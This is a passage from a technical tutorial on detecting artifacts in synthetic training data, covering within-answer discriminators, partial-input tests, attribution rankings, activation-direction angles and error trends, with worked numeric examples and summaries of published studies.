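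Mark B is more useful than mark A to the task model, the reverse of their order for the real-versus-synthetic classifier. Mark A occurs in 80% of the synthetic summaries whether or not they contain an error, so it does not predict the answer. A task model that flags a summary exactly when it has mark B classifies 90% of the synthetic summaries correctly but only half of the real ones, a transfer gap of 40 points.

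Developers can detect mark B by training one discriminator on the summaries with an error and another on those without. Among summaries with an error, 90% of the synthetic ones and 50% of the real ones contain mark B, so labeling summaries that have the mark as synthetic gives a balanced accuracy of (90% + 50%)/2 = 70%. Among summaries without an error, 10% of the synthetic ones and 50% of the real ones contain it, so labeling summaries that lack the mark as synthetic also gives a balanced accuracy of 70%.

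| Accuracy using one mark | Mark A | Mark B |
|---|---|---|
| Real versus synthetic, all summaries | 80% | 50% |
| Real versus synthetic, summaries with an error | 80% | 70% |
| Real versus synthetic, summaries without an error | 80% | 70% |
| Error or no error, synthetic summaries | 50% | 90% |
| Error or no error, real summaries | 50% | 50% |

A pooled discriminator can therefore flag a harmless artifact and miss a harmful one. It compares the distribution of texts, P(x), between the two sources, while the task model learns the probability of each answer given the text, P(y | x). Two sources can have the same P(x) but different P(y | x).

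### Giving the discriminator the answer

Instead of training a separate discriminator for each answer, developers can train a *joint discriminator*, a single classifier that receives the answer as an extra input. If it is a fine-tuned language model, they can write the answer at the start of each summary. A logistic regression only adds up its inputs, so it also needs the product of the answer and each other input. If developers code an error as +1 and no error as −1, and code mark B in the same way, the product of the two is +1 in 90% of the synthetic summaries and 50% of the real ones, which is enough to give the 70% accuracy. Both sources must have the same mix of answers, or the answer itself helps to reveal the source.

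Both remedies still detect mark A, so a high score does not show that an artifact is linked to the answer. Developers can check each candidate artifact by subtracting its frequency in cases without an error from its frequency in cases with one. The difference for mark A is 0 percentage points in both sources, while the difference for mark B is 80 points in the synthetic summaries and 0 in the real ones. With 200 real summaries with an error and 200 without, the standard error of the real difference is 5 points, so sampling error could not explain the 80-point gap between the sources.

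A strong harmless mark can also hide a harmful one. When both are present, adding the answer barely raises the best possible balanced accuracy but raises the AUC from 0.80 to 0.86, so AUC is the better measure for this comparison.

### The cost in labeled real cases

Developers can train and test a pooled discriminator without an expert because they know where each case came from. For the other two kinds, they need an expert's answer for every real case in the training and test sets.

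Separate discriminators also divide the real cases between them. In the running example, 200 of the 400 real summaries contain an error. If developers use half of the real summaries for testing, each discriminator has 100 real test summaries, while a pooled discriminator has 200. If the true accuracy is 0.55, the chance of a significant result at the 5% level falls from 64% to 41%. Raising that chance to 80% requires about 310 real test summaries for each answer. A joint discriminator can use all 200 test summaries, but it has to learn how the features combine with the answer.

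Examples with rare answers take the most work to collect. If only 5% of real summaries contained an error, an expert would have to read about 4,000 summaries to find 200 with one.

Developers can save some of this work by starting with the synthetic cases, whose answers they already have. They can then have the expert look first at the candidates that predict the answer there. This order can miss a feature that predicts the answer in real cases but not in synthetic ones. The task model then misses a useful clue, which only labeled real cases can reveal.

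### How artifacts become linked to answers

Artifacts often predict the answer when developers plant flaws. A prompt for a summary with a hidden error differs from a prompt for a correct one, and any writing habit that only one prompt triggers will predict the answer. Programs with inserted bugs have the same problem if researchers edit only the buggy ones. *HaluEval* (2023), a benchmark for detecting false statements by language models, contains 30,000 false samples that ChatGPT wrote through an automatic two-step process. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that answer length correlates with the label across this benchmark's tasks.

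The examples in a prompt can also link words to answers. Proebsting and Poliak gave their language models instructions with an example for each answer. The example of a hypothesis that might be true contained "Someone". Llama 2 then used the word 4,092 times in its hypotheses, almost always with that answer. In Mistral's set, 99% of the 16,707 uses of "There" were in hypotheses that followed from the premise.

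Artifacts also become linked to the answer when developers use synthetic cases for one answer only, perhaps because real cases with that answer are rare. Every difference between real and synthetic cases then predicts the answer, including otherwise harmless ones. Suppose all summaries with an error are synthetic and all those without are real. The rule "milligrams means error" is now 80% accurate in training but still 50% accurate on real summaries. The pooled discriminator is the right tool here, because its balanced accuracy at telling real from synthetic cases is also its balanced accuracy at predicting the answer.

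In *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) trained ten detectors on true articles written by people and fake ones written by people or ChatGPT. On a test set of celebrity news, the detectors recognised 98% to nearly 100% of ChatGPT's fakes but only 56% to 78% of the human ones. They also did much worse on true articles that ChatGPT had paraphrased than on the human originals, which suggests that they used ChatGPT's style as a sign of falsehood, not just that its fakes were easier to detect. Adding paraphrased true articles to the training data narrowed the gap.

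### Digits and heart ultrasound

In *Synthetic Simplicity*, Babu, Sathish and colleagues (2024) varied how strongly an image's class was linked to whether it was real or synthetic. Their parameter α is the share of real images in the first class and the share of synthetic images in the second. At α = 1, the first class is entirely real and the second entirely synthetic. At α = 0 this is reversed, and at α = 0.5 each class is half real and half synthetic.

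If a discriminator labels a share b of each source correctly, its output predicts the class with accuracy

αb + (1 − α)(1 − b)

For b = 0.80, as with mark A, this is 80% at α = 1, 74% at α = 0.9 and 50% at α = 0.5. Balanced mixing therefore removes the link between the mark and the answer, but the sources remain just as easy to tell apart.

The first experiment used handwritten 2s and 4s and synthetic versions from a diffusion model. Babu and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on 6,000 images of each digit. They tested it on 1,000 real and 1,000 synthetic images of each digit.

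The second used heart ultrasound images from CAMUS, a public collection covering more than 500 patients. The task was to tell views of two heart chambers from views of four. Another diffusion model made the synthetic images from outlines of the heart's structures. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 network on 400 images of each view and tested it on 100 real and 100 synthetic images for each view.

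At α = 1, all two-chamber training images were real and all four-chamber ones were synthetic. The network did well on new images with the same pairing of view and source, but its accuracy on real four-chamber and synthetic two-chamber images was nearly zero. Random guessing would have been right about half the time, so accuracy near zero shows that the network was classifying by source. At α = 0, it failed on the other two groups instead. Near α = 0.5, accuracy was similar for all four groups. Results for the digits followed the same pattern.

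An ordinary held-out test would not have exposed the failure, because its images would have had the same pairing as the training images.

Accuracy fell more abruptly for the ultrasound images than for the digits as α moved towards either extreme. Babu and colleagues suggest that the network relies more on the source when the real task is harder. That is plausible, but the two experiments also used different networks, generators and training lengths, and the digit experiment had 15 times as many images.

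*Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models* (Su, Cardie and Nakov, 2023) reports a comparable experiment with text, which shows how sharply a link between an article's source and its label can affect a detector. The experiment varied the share of machine-written articles among the fake training articles. When all true training articles were machine-written and all fake ones human-written, the detector recognised only 4.41% of machine-written fakes. When a third of the fake training articles were machine-written, it recognised 98.04%. Every human-written training article was still fake, however, so this improvement doesn't show how well the detector handles human-written true news. Detectors trained only on human-written articles, both true and fake, did almost as well on machine-written news as on human-written news.

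### Security labels

*The Risk of Image Generator-Specific Traces in Synthetic Training Data* (Wimmer, Söllinger and Uhl, 2024) reports the same problem in an industrial task. A company sells hologram labels that prove a product is genuine. Peeling one off exposes a grid pattern, which a classifier must recognise in smartphone scans.

The researchers had about 240,000 real training scans of intact labels and 20,000 of labels with the pattern. For each class, they trained two generators, BicycleGAN (a GAN) and Palette (a diffusion model). They then trained classifiers on different combinations and tested them on about 29,000 real scans. The table gives the results for cropped images.

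| Intact labels in training | Labels with the pattern in training | Accuracy on intact labels | Accuracy on labels with the pattern | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | 99% | 84% | 91% |
| BicycleGAN | Real | 12% | 98% | 56% |
| Palette | Real | 42% | 96% | 76% |
| BicycleGAN | BicycleGAN | 99% | 69% | 83% |
| Palette | Palette | 88% | 73% | 81% |

The 76% is probably a mistake, since 42% and 96% average to 69%. Either way, replacing one class with synthetic images hurt performance more than replacing both. The classifiers classified most real scans of intact labels as having the pattern, because all the real scans in their training data had it. With uncropped BicycleGAN images, they misclassified nearly every intact label this way.

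Training on synthetic images of both classes still left a shortfall of 8 to 10 points. A link between source and answer may have contributed to this too, because each copy of a generator left its own traces. Wimmer and colleagues measured these "fingerprints" by averaging the frequency spectra of 5,000 synthetic images and subtracting the average for 5,000 real ones. The fingerprints differed between generators and between the two classes. The same could happen with text if developers use one prompt for flawed cases and another for clean ones. Other faults in the synthetic images may also have contributed to the shortfall. BicycleGAN never produced a pattern that covered only a small part of a label, and Palette seemed to have memorised some training scans.

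The researchers then tried two methods of removing the fingerprints. One subtracts the average difference in spectrum from each synthetic image, and the other removes peaks in the spectrum.

| Training images | Untreated | Average difference subtracted | Peaks removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BicycleGAN for intact labels, real for the rest | 56% | 62% | 51% |
| BicycleGAN for both | 83% | 81% | 57% |
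| Palette for both | 81% | 65% | 56% |

Neither method came close to the 91% from real images, and most results got worse. The published figures for Palette combined with real images are identical to those for BicycleGAN, probably because of a copying error, so the table omits them.

This experiment cannot show how much harm the fingerprints did, because removing the peaks hardly changed them. The removal also altered colour and brightness in some images. Retraining a discriminator on the treated images would have shown how much of the difference between real and synthetic images remained before anyone trained another classifier.

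### Newer studies of the same failure

*Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut for Training-Free Generative Replay-based Class Incremental Learning* (2026) studies models that learn new classes of images in stages. The developers are not allowed to keep old photographs, so they replace them with generated ones. At every stage, the model therefore trains on synthetic images of the old classes and real images of the new ones.

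When the model learned CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, in ten stages, its average accuracy was 33.27%. Joint training, the usual upper reference in this field, reached 70.45%. The model could still distinguish classes from the same stage, but it assigned most real photographs of old classes to the newest classes.

The researchers fixed this by comparing real and synthetic images within each class, much as a within-answer discriminator does. For each new class, they subtracted the average features of the synthetic images from the features of each real image, which largely cancelled out what the class had in common. They then found the main directions of the remaining differences and shrank the model's features along them. Together with steps that aligned the averages of the two sources and of each class, this raised accuracy to 69.73%.

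The recovery is good evidence that the source had misled the model, since the researchers used the same generated images for the old classes. Shrinking the features along these directions by 80% worked best. Removing them completely lowered accuracy to 56.92%, evidently because the directions also carried information about the classes.

In language model training, an artifact can predict the answer when different writers produce the preferred and rejected responses. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied direct preference optimisation in *More is Less*. This method trains a model to make the preferred response in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely. When GPT-4o wrote the preferred responses and the model being trained wrote the rejected ones, a linear classifier separated the two groups by a wide margin. The training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, but the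 model remained easy to manipulate into harmful answers. Models were safest when they had written both responses and a separate scoring model had chosen between them.

The researchers conclude that the models learned superficial cues instead of safe behaviour. A competing explanation is that models learn better from text similar to their own, whether or not the writer reveals which response is preferred. The choice of writers made little difference to scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning, so the harm depended on what the researchers measured.

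### When synthetic cases balance a real dataset

Synthetic cases added to remove one link between a feature and the answer can introduce another. Suppose 95 of 100 real photographs of landbirds show land in the background, and 95 of 100 real photographs of waterbirds show water. To balance the set, developers add 90 synthetic images of landbirds on water and 90 of waterbirds on land. The background alone no longer predicts the bird. But the background combined with whether the image is real or synthetic predicts it for 370 of the 380 images, or 97%, because a water background indicates a waterbird in a real image and a landbird in a synthetic one.

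Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023) prove in *From Fake to Real* that adding synthetic images can never completely avoid this problem, because the real images stay unchanged and their backgrounds still predict the bird. The theorem does not show that a model will use the combination of background and source, which requires it to tell real images from synthetic ones.

The proposed remedy is to train the model first on a balanced synthetic set and then on the real images. The table shows results for photographs of dogs and birds, averaged over several strengths of bias. Worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy on any combination of animal and background.

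| Training | Worst-group accuracy on real images |
|---|---|
| Real images only | 30.6% |
| Balanced synthetic images only | 51.2% |
| Real images mixed with a balanced synthetic set | 48.9% |
| Real images mixed with synthetic ones that fill the gaps | 59.5% |
| Real images first, then synthetic | 59.6% |
| Synthetic images first, then real | 72.6% |

Qraitem and colleagues attribute the gain to keeping real and synthetic images apart, so that training never rewards the model for comparing them. Training in the reverse order also keeps them apart but did no better than the best mixture, so finishing on real images must account for part of the gain. The balance of the synthetic set also matters. In a test on photographs of faces, worst-group accuracy was 82.3% after training on a balanced synthetic set and 69.6% after training on one with the same bias as the real data.

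### Partial-input tests

A *partial-input test* measures directly how well artifacts predict the answer. Developers train a simple model to predict the answer from the candidates alone, or from a version of each case without the information an expert would need. If the model does well on held-out synthetic cases, those cases contain artifacts that reveal the answer.

The test became well known through research on natural-language inference, where the answer depends on both a premise and a hypothesis. Gururangan and colleagues withheld the premise and trained fastText, a simple classifier based on single words and word pairs. It succeeded, as described earlier, because of the habits of the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses. For instance, workers often added a purpose when writing a hypothesis that might be true, as in "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family."

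A classifier can need even fewer clues to predict the answer when the text was written by a language model. Proebsting and Poliak limited a simple classifier to the ten most informative words, which they chose with a chi-squared test, a standard check of whether a word and an answer are associated. The classifier exceeded 60% accuracy on each of their three generated datasets, but on the human-written one it barely beat always giving the most common answer. For a separate list of give-away words, they kept those that appeared with one answer at least 80% of the time and sorted them by frequency. Mark B would qualify for such a list, since 900 of the 1,000 synthetic summaries that contain it have an error.

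For discharge summaries, developers could run the test in two ways:

1. Give the model only the candidates, such as the presence of marks A and B. This shows how much the known artifacts give away.
2. Give the model the full text with every drug name and dose replaced by a placeholder. This can also reveal artifacts that nobody has listed.

A score near chance doesn't rule out an artifact, since a simple model may miss combinations of features. A high score needs a further check, because the clue may also predict the answer in real cases. Patients who take many drugs may suffer more medication errors, for example, so a model that counts placeholders could do better than chance on real summaries too. Developers should apply the trained model to real cases without retraining it. With mark B, its accuracy would fall from 90% on synthetic cases to 50% on real ones.

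Answer length is one of these uncertain clues. In *HaluEval*, it may be an artifact of how ChatGPT wrote the false answers. But *The Illusion of Progress* also used length alone to detect false answers that a Llama model gave to ordinary questions. Length scored 0.67 on average, against 0.68 to 0.78 for five other methods. So length has some predictive value even when nobody wrote the false answers on purpose.

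*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) applied a similar control to 22 methods for detecting false answers from language models. Most of these methods use a model's internal activations. The control uses only the overlap in wording between false answers and reference answers.

| Collection | How the answers arose | AUC of the text-only control |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Supplied in pairs | 0.98 |
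| Legal questions | Supplied in pairs | 0.89 |
| MedHallu | Supplied in pairs | 0.71 |
| TruthfulQA | Supplied in pairs | 0.69 |
| RAGTruth and HaluBench | Written freely by a model | About 0.50 |

On the supplied pairs, methods that could exploit the wording reached AUCs of 0.85 to 1.00. On freely written answers, most methods were near chance. Two classifiers trained on labeled activations reached about 0.91 on HaluBench, but no method did clearly better than chance on RAGTruth.

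The comparison suggests that much of the earlier success came from how researchers had built the collections, but it doesn't show exactly how much, because the collections also differ in subject and difficulty. The control also isn't a strict partial-input test, because it uses the reference answer. As published, its formula gives one number for each pair of answers, and the paper doesn't make clear how to use that number to rank a single answer as true or false.

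A partial-input test needs fewer labeled real cases than a within-answer discriminator, because its model trains only on synthetic cases. With 100 labeled real summaries, half of which contain an error, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is 5 points. That is small enough to distinguish mark B, at 50%, from a clue that keeps its 90% accuracy on real cases.

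## Comparing the features that the two models rely on

A partial-input test shows that an artifact could reveal the answer, but not that the trained task model uses it. Developers can get a first indication of whether it does by checking whether the task model and the discriminator rely on the same features. They can compare how the two models rank the features, or compare directions in the task model's internal representation. They can also check whether the task model makes more errors on the real cases that the discriminator rates most likely to be real.

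### Overlap between feature rankings

To compare rankings, developers take one set of held-out cases and one list of features for both models. They compute attributions with the same method, such as Shapley values, average the absolute values over the cases, and rank the features for each model. *Feature agreement*, one of six measures defined in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), is the share of the top k features that two rankings have in common:

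feature agreement = (number of features in both top k lists) / k

Stricter measures also require the shared features to have the same rank or the same sign. Two unrelated rankings of p features share, on average, a fraction k/p of their top k. With 50 features and k = 10, that is two of the top ten, and they share five or more only about 2% of the time.

The rankings in the running example might look like this (the figures are invented, and the discriminator receives the answer as an extra input):

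| Feature | Discriminator | Task model | Model trained on real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder such as "[NAME]" | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| "Milligrams" (mark A) | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Sentence about a checked dose (mark B) | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Length | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Amount of the dose | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Number of drugs | 6 | 3 | 2 |

Mark B is among the top three features for both the discriminator and the task model, even though Spearman's rank correlation between the two models' feature rankings is a seemingly reassuring −0.60. Mark B also ranks three places higher for the task model than for the model trained on real cases. The rank of a single feature can therefore reveal more than the overall correlation.

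The third model also helps with features that matter to almost any classifier, which can make two rankings agree without any artifact. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, use such a model to check whether image classifiers rely on a patient's sex or a similar attribute. They train one classifier to predict the attribute and a baseline to do the task on data balanced for the attribute. They then divide each image into regions, rank the regions by average attribution, and take each region's median rank over the test images. Besides simple correlations between the rankings, they compute partial correlations. The standard formula, with T for the task model, D for the discriminator and B for the baseline, is

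r(T, D given B) = (r_TD − r_TB × r_DB) / √((1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_DB²))

If r_TD is 0.60, r_TB is 0.70 and r_DB is 0.50, the partial correlation is 0.40. The baseline explains only part of the agreement between the task model and the discriminator.

Achara and colleagues tested the method on photographs of faces, chest X-rays and brain scans. They report that the correlations were stable across random seeds and varied with how strongly the attribute was linked to the answer in training. They describe the result as correlational evidence. For synthetic text, the natural baseline is a task model trained on real cases, but that model may be poor if there are only 200 real cases.

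Rankings can mislead in several ways:

- **The two models may use the same words for different reasons.** A discriminator may look at "50 milligrams" because of the spelling, and the task model because of the number. If the features are whole phrases, the overlap is high even though the task model ignores the artifact.
- **A pooled discriminator gives mark B no weight.** It can therefore rank the mark last even when the task model uses nothing else.
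- **The attribution method affects the ranking.** As *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) notes, common methods often differ markedly in which features they rank as important.

Developers can choose an attribution method by training a model to use a known shortcut and checking which methods find it. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) does this with text classifiers, using shortcuts such as a particular sequence of words. Some method settings that earlier work had dismissed as inferior were better at finding the shortcuts.

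### Comparing the sources through the task model

Developers can train a discriminator on the task model's attributions instead of comparing two rankings. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) compute Shapley values for familiar and new cases and train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of values apart. An AUC near 0.5 means the classifier found no difference in how the task model uses its features. For a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value of feature j is a_j(x_j − μ_j), where a_j is the feature's weight and μ_j is its mean. A feature with zero weight always has a Shapley value of zero, so it cannot help the classifier separate the sources, however much the feature differs between them.

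In one test, two features had a correlation of 0 in the old data and 0.2 in the new, and the task was to predict their product. With 50,000 samples from each source, separate tests of the two features found no difference (p = 0.33 and 0.60), while tests of their Shapley values found a clear difference. An ordinary discriminator that took both features as input might have detected it too.

Mougan and colleagues also show that attributions can change even when the distribution of predictions stays the same. Suppose a model adds two features. In the old data, the first ranges from 0 to 1 and the second from 1 to 2, and in the new data the ranges are swapped. The attributions differ, but the predictions have the same distribution.

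In the running example, this method correctly ignores mark A if the task model does. But if the task model flags every summary that has mark B, the method misses that too, because the mark's Shapley values have the same distribution in both sources. To catch this, developers would have to compare the sources separately for each answer.

Some evidence suggests that differences matter most in the parts of a case that a model uses. In *Detecting domain shift in multiple instance learning for digital pathology*, Pocevičiūtė, Eilertsen and colleagues (2023) trained ten models to find breast-cancer metastases in microscope slides of lymph nodes. The models divide each slide into patches and give each patch an attention score, which determines how much the patch counts towards the answer. The researchers tested the models on 629 slides from the same collection as the training data and 302 from a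 hospital in another country. They also divided the hospital's slides into subsets by lymph node type and cancer type.

For each dataset, they used the Fréchet distance, which compares means and covariances, to measure how much the patch features differed from those of the original test slides. They then correlated this distance with the drop in the models' performance.

| Features compared | Mean correlation with the drop | Standard deviation over ten models |
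|---|---|---|
| The 64 patches with the highest attention | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| The model's second-to-last layer | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| Average of all patches | 0.49 | 0.28 |

Randomly chosen patches gave the worst results, so using fewer patches did not by itself improve the prediction. However, each model contributed only a handful of overlapping datasets. The researchers also tried several numbers of patches and reported the best result from the same data, so 0.70 is somewhat optimistic. The distance did not distinguish harmful shifts from helpful ones, and the models did better on one group of the new hospital's slides than on the original test slides. All the slides were real, so the study does not show how well the measure would work for a generator's artifacts.

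### The angle between source and answer directions

A neural network represents each case as a list of numbers, its *activations*. Developers can look for source and answer information there, without naming any features:

1. Take equal numbers of cases with each answer from each source, run them through the trained task model, and record the activations at one layer.
2. Train one linear classifier to predict the source from the activations and another to predict the answer. Their weights give a source direction w_s and an answer direction w_a.
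3. Calculate the cosine of the angle between the two directions:

cos θ = (w_s · w_a) / (|w_s| |w_a|)

A cosine of 0 means that the directions are perpendicular, and 1 or −1 means that they lie on the same line.

To judge a value in between, developers need to know which values would arise by chance. A random vector of length 1 in d dimensions has d coordinates whose squares sum to 1, so the average square is 1/d. Its cosine with any fixed direction behaves like one of these coordinates, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d. With 4,096 dimensions, that is 1/64, or about 0.016.

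A cosine of 0.20 is almost 13 standard deviations from zero, so two random directions would practically never produce it. But the alignment is still small. The angle between the directions is 78 degrees, and only 4% of the source direction's squared length (the square of the cosine) lies along the answer direction.

Even the comparison with chance assumes that the directions could point anywhere. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that their activations from a large language model had 8,192 dimensions but varied mainly along fewer than 100. If both directions lay within 100 dimensions, the cosine between random directions would have a standard deviation of 0.1, and a cosine of 0.20 would be unremarkable. Developers can measure how much the cosine varies by chance by shuffling the source labels within each answer and refitting the source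 classifier many times.

Ying and colleagues also use a cosine that takes the spread of the activations into account:

weighted cosine = (w_sᵀ Σ w_a) / √((w_sᵀ Σ w_s)(w_aᵀ Σ w_a))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations on the test cases. The formula gives the correlation between the two classifiers' scores on those cases. If two activations have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8, and each classifier uses a different one, the ordinary cosine is 0 but the weighted cosine is 0.8.

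Ying and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise true statements of various kinds and tested each on the other kinds. The weighted cosine between two classifiers accounted for 98% of the variation in how well they transferred, and the ordinary cosine for 56%. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), the ordinary cosine accounted for 35% of the variation in a similar comparison. Both studies compared answer directions from different datasets, so they support using the weighted cosine to measure similarity but not to test for artifacts.

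#### What can distort the angle

The procedure balances the answers between the real and synthetic cases because an imbalance can create an angle between the two models' directions that has nothing to do with artifacts. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a classifier for one property can also put weight on features of a correlated property, even when the first property's own features are enough for 100% accuracy.

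Noise can distort the angle too. Suppose the first activation is the source, coded as +1 or −1, plus random noise, and the second is that noise alone. The best source classifier subtracts the second from the first, which cancels the noise. If the answer classifier uses only the second activation, the cosine is −0.71, even though that activation has the same distribution in both sources. Using the difference between the two sources' average activations instead gives a cosine of 0, because only the first activation's average differs. The weighted formula also gives 0.

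In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) tested this difference of averages on planted artifacts. They put a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma images in a skin-cancer dataset and brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group. They calculated each artifact's true direction from pairs of images with and without it. In every convolutional layer of one network, the difference of averages was closer to the true direction than the classifier's weights were, although the weights separated the images better.

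The task model may use the source even when the cosine is small. Ying and colleagues found five mutually perpendicular directions that all distinguished true from false statements across different kinds of statements. Two classifiers can therefore rely on perpendicular directions that carry much the same information. As with attributions, a pooled source classifier misses mark B, so developers should fit a separate source direction for each answer.

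A highly accurate source classifier also does not show that the task model uses the source. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) adds a label for each image's domain, such as photograph or sketch, to an image classifier's representation without changing any of its predictions. A linear classifier can then read the domain from the representation. Even a direction that predicts the answer may have little influence on it. When Ying and colleagues shifted a model's activations along the most general truth direction, its answers became slightly worse.

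### Discriminative Span

In some datasets, the synthetic version of a case is supposed to have a different answer from the real one. *Discriminative Span as a Predictor of Synthetic Data Utility via Classifier Reconstruction* (Desai and Narendra, 2026) studies image tasks in which real positive cases are scarce, so a generator edits real negative images into positive ones. For example, it adds signs of pneumonia to a healthy patient's chest X-ray. The training set then consists of real negatives and synthetic positives.

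Their measure, *Discriminative Span*, estimates how much of the answer direction these edits contain:

1. Convert every image into an embedding with a frozen pretrained network.
2. For each pair, subtract the real image's embedding from the synthetic one's. The result is a difference vector.
3. Train a linear classifier on real positives and real negatives. Its weights w are the answer direction.
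4. Find w_proj, the combination of difference vectors that comes closest to w.
5. Calculate Discriminative Span = 1 − |w − w_proj| / |w|.

For an exact projection, this equals 1 − sin θ, where θ is the angle between w and the span of the difference vectors. A value of 1 means the edits contain the whole answer direction, and 0 means they contain none of it.

There are about 1,000 pairs and at most 512 dimensions, so noise alone can make the difference vectors span the entire space, and every direction then fits perfectly. Desai and Narendra therefore keep only the main directions of variation and use ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. Without the penalty, the chest X-rays scored about 1 in all three embeddings, even though they gave the worst training results.

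For each of five datasets, the researchers trained three image networks on real negatives and synthetic positives and recorded the best F1 score.

| Dataset | How they made the positives | Best F1 | Span, CLIP | Span, DINOv2 | Span, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | AI image editor with eight prompts | 0.639 | 0.214 | 0.311 | 0.380 |
| Apples to oranges | CycleGAN, an image-translation network | 0.885 | 0.665 | 0.578 | 0.563 |
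| Skin lesions | Real lesions blended into healthy skin | 0.977 | 0.635 | 0.640 | 0.462 |
| Horses to zebras | CycleGAN | 0.981 | 0.715 | 0.679 | 0.576 |
| Watermarks | The word "CONFIDENTIAL" on photographs of cats | 0.989 | 0.652 | 0.637 | 0.549 |

They compared Discriminative Span with a *linear probe*, a logistic regression trained on the embeddings of real negatives and synthetic positives and tested on those of real positives and negatives. The next table gives the correlations with F1. The last two rows are recalculated from the published values, excluding the pneumonia dataset.

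| Measure | CLIP | DINOv2 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative Span | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Linear probe | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fréchet distance | 0.52 | 0.11 | −0.96 |
| Discriminative Span, without pneumonia | 0.04 | 0.87 | −0.27 |
| Linear probe, without pneumonia | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The pneumonia dataset is so far from the rest that it produces most of the correlation for Discriminative Span in two of the three embeddings. The linear probe's correlation depends much less on that dataset, but four datasets are too few for a firm conclusion about either. It is also unclear what the F1 scores measure. According to an appendix, the test sets combined real negatives with synthetic positives. If so, a high F1 would not show that a network can recognise real positives.

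Desai and Narendra argue that their measure is still useful because the probe needs extra real positives for testing. But the probe trains on synthetic positives, so it can be tested on all the same real positives that Discriminative Span needs for its answer direction. They argue more convincingly that the part of w that the difference vectors cannot reproduce shows what the edits lack, while the probe gives only a score.

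Overlap is desirable here because each pair differs in both source and answer. If the edits had no component along the answer direction, the generator would have failed to add the disease. In the angle test, by contrast, both sources have the same mix of answers, so there is no reason to expect the source direction to overlap with the answer direction.

However, a high Discriminative Span does not rule out artifacts. If the editor adds convincing pneumonia and also blurs every image slightly, the difference vectors still contain the answer direction. In training, the blur appears in every positive image and no negative one, so a model can use it to classify them perfectly. Desai and Narendra call a high value necessary but not sufficient for good results on new cases.

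### Errors at different discriminator scores

If artifacts mislead the task model, its errors may be more frequent on real cases that look least like the synthetic ones. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, propose labeling the new cases that a discriminator most confidently identifies as new and measuring the task model's accuracy on them. Developers who have answers for all their real test cases can examine the full range of scores. They score each case with a discriminator that has not trained on it and fit a logistic regression:

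ln(P(error) / (1 − P(error))) = a + b × s

P(error) is the probability that the task model is wrong, and s is the discriminator's log-odds that the case is real. A positive b means errors become more common as s rises.

Suppose the developers divide 200 real summaries into four equal groups by score. They also test a model trained on other real summaries (the figures are invented):

| Discriminator's score | Error of the task model | Error of the model trained on real cases |
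|---|---|---|
| Least clearly real | 10% | 12% |
| Second group | 14% | 14% |
| Third group | 22% | 18% |
| Most clearly real | 34% | 28% |

The task model's error rises by 24 points, about three standard errors. But the error of the model trained on real cases also rises, by 16 points, so most of the increase is probably due to harder summaries. With 50 summaries per group, the remaining 8 points could well be chance.

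Rabanser and colleagues report that their check distinguished harmful from harmless changes in image data and needed only a small fraction of the labels. In one experiment, a classifier was trained on objects photographed from one range of angles and tested on the opposite range. The tests detected the change easily, but the classifier's accuracy did not drop.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, use the discriminator to divide a drop in performance into parts. Let π be the discriminator's estimated probability that a case is real, with both sources given equal total weight. Weighting each synthetic case by π and each real case by 1 − π gives both sets the same distribution of texts, concentrated on those that are common in both. For a task model with 5% error on synthetic cases and 20% on real ones, the results might be:

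| Step | Error | Increase | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic cases, unweighted | 5% | | |
| Synthetic cases, weighted by π | 8% | 3 points | Real cases include more of the hard but familiar kinds |
| Real cases, weighted by 1 − π | 12% | 4 points | Similar texts have different answers |
| Real cases, unweighted | 20% | 8 points | The model fails on kinds that are rare in the synthetic data |

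The three increases add up to the transfer gap of 15 points, but how the gap is divided among them depends on what the discriminator can detect. For example, a task model that flags every summary with mark B would have an error of 10% on synthetic summaries and 50% on real ones, a gap of 40 points. If the discriminator can read only mark B, the method attributes all 40 points to different answers for similar texts. If it can also check the doses, the method attributes about 11 points to hard but familiar cases, 29 to rare ones, and none to different answers.

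The trend in errors can disappear for the same reason. If a pooled discriminator uses only mark A, the task model's error rate is 50% among summaries both with and without the mark, so b is zero. A discriminator that also receives the answers scores a summary as more likely real when mark B or the error appears without the other. The task model gets exactly these summaries wrong, so its error rate is 100% at the higher score and 0% at the lower one.

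This comparison is uninformative when the discriminator separates real from synthetic cases almost perfectly. Almost every real case then scores close to the maximum, the order of the cases is mostly noise, and the weights in Cai and colleagues' method depend on very few cases. Before comparing features, developers should remove obvious differences between the real and synthetic cases, such as placeholders, and train a new discriminator.

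### What overlap shows about reliance

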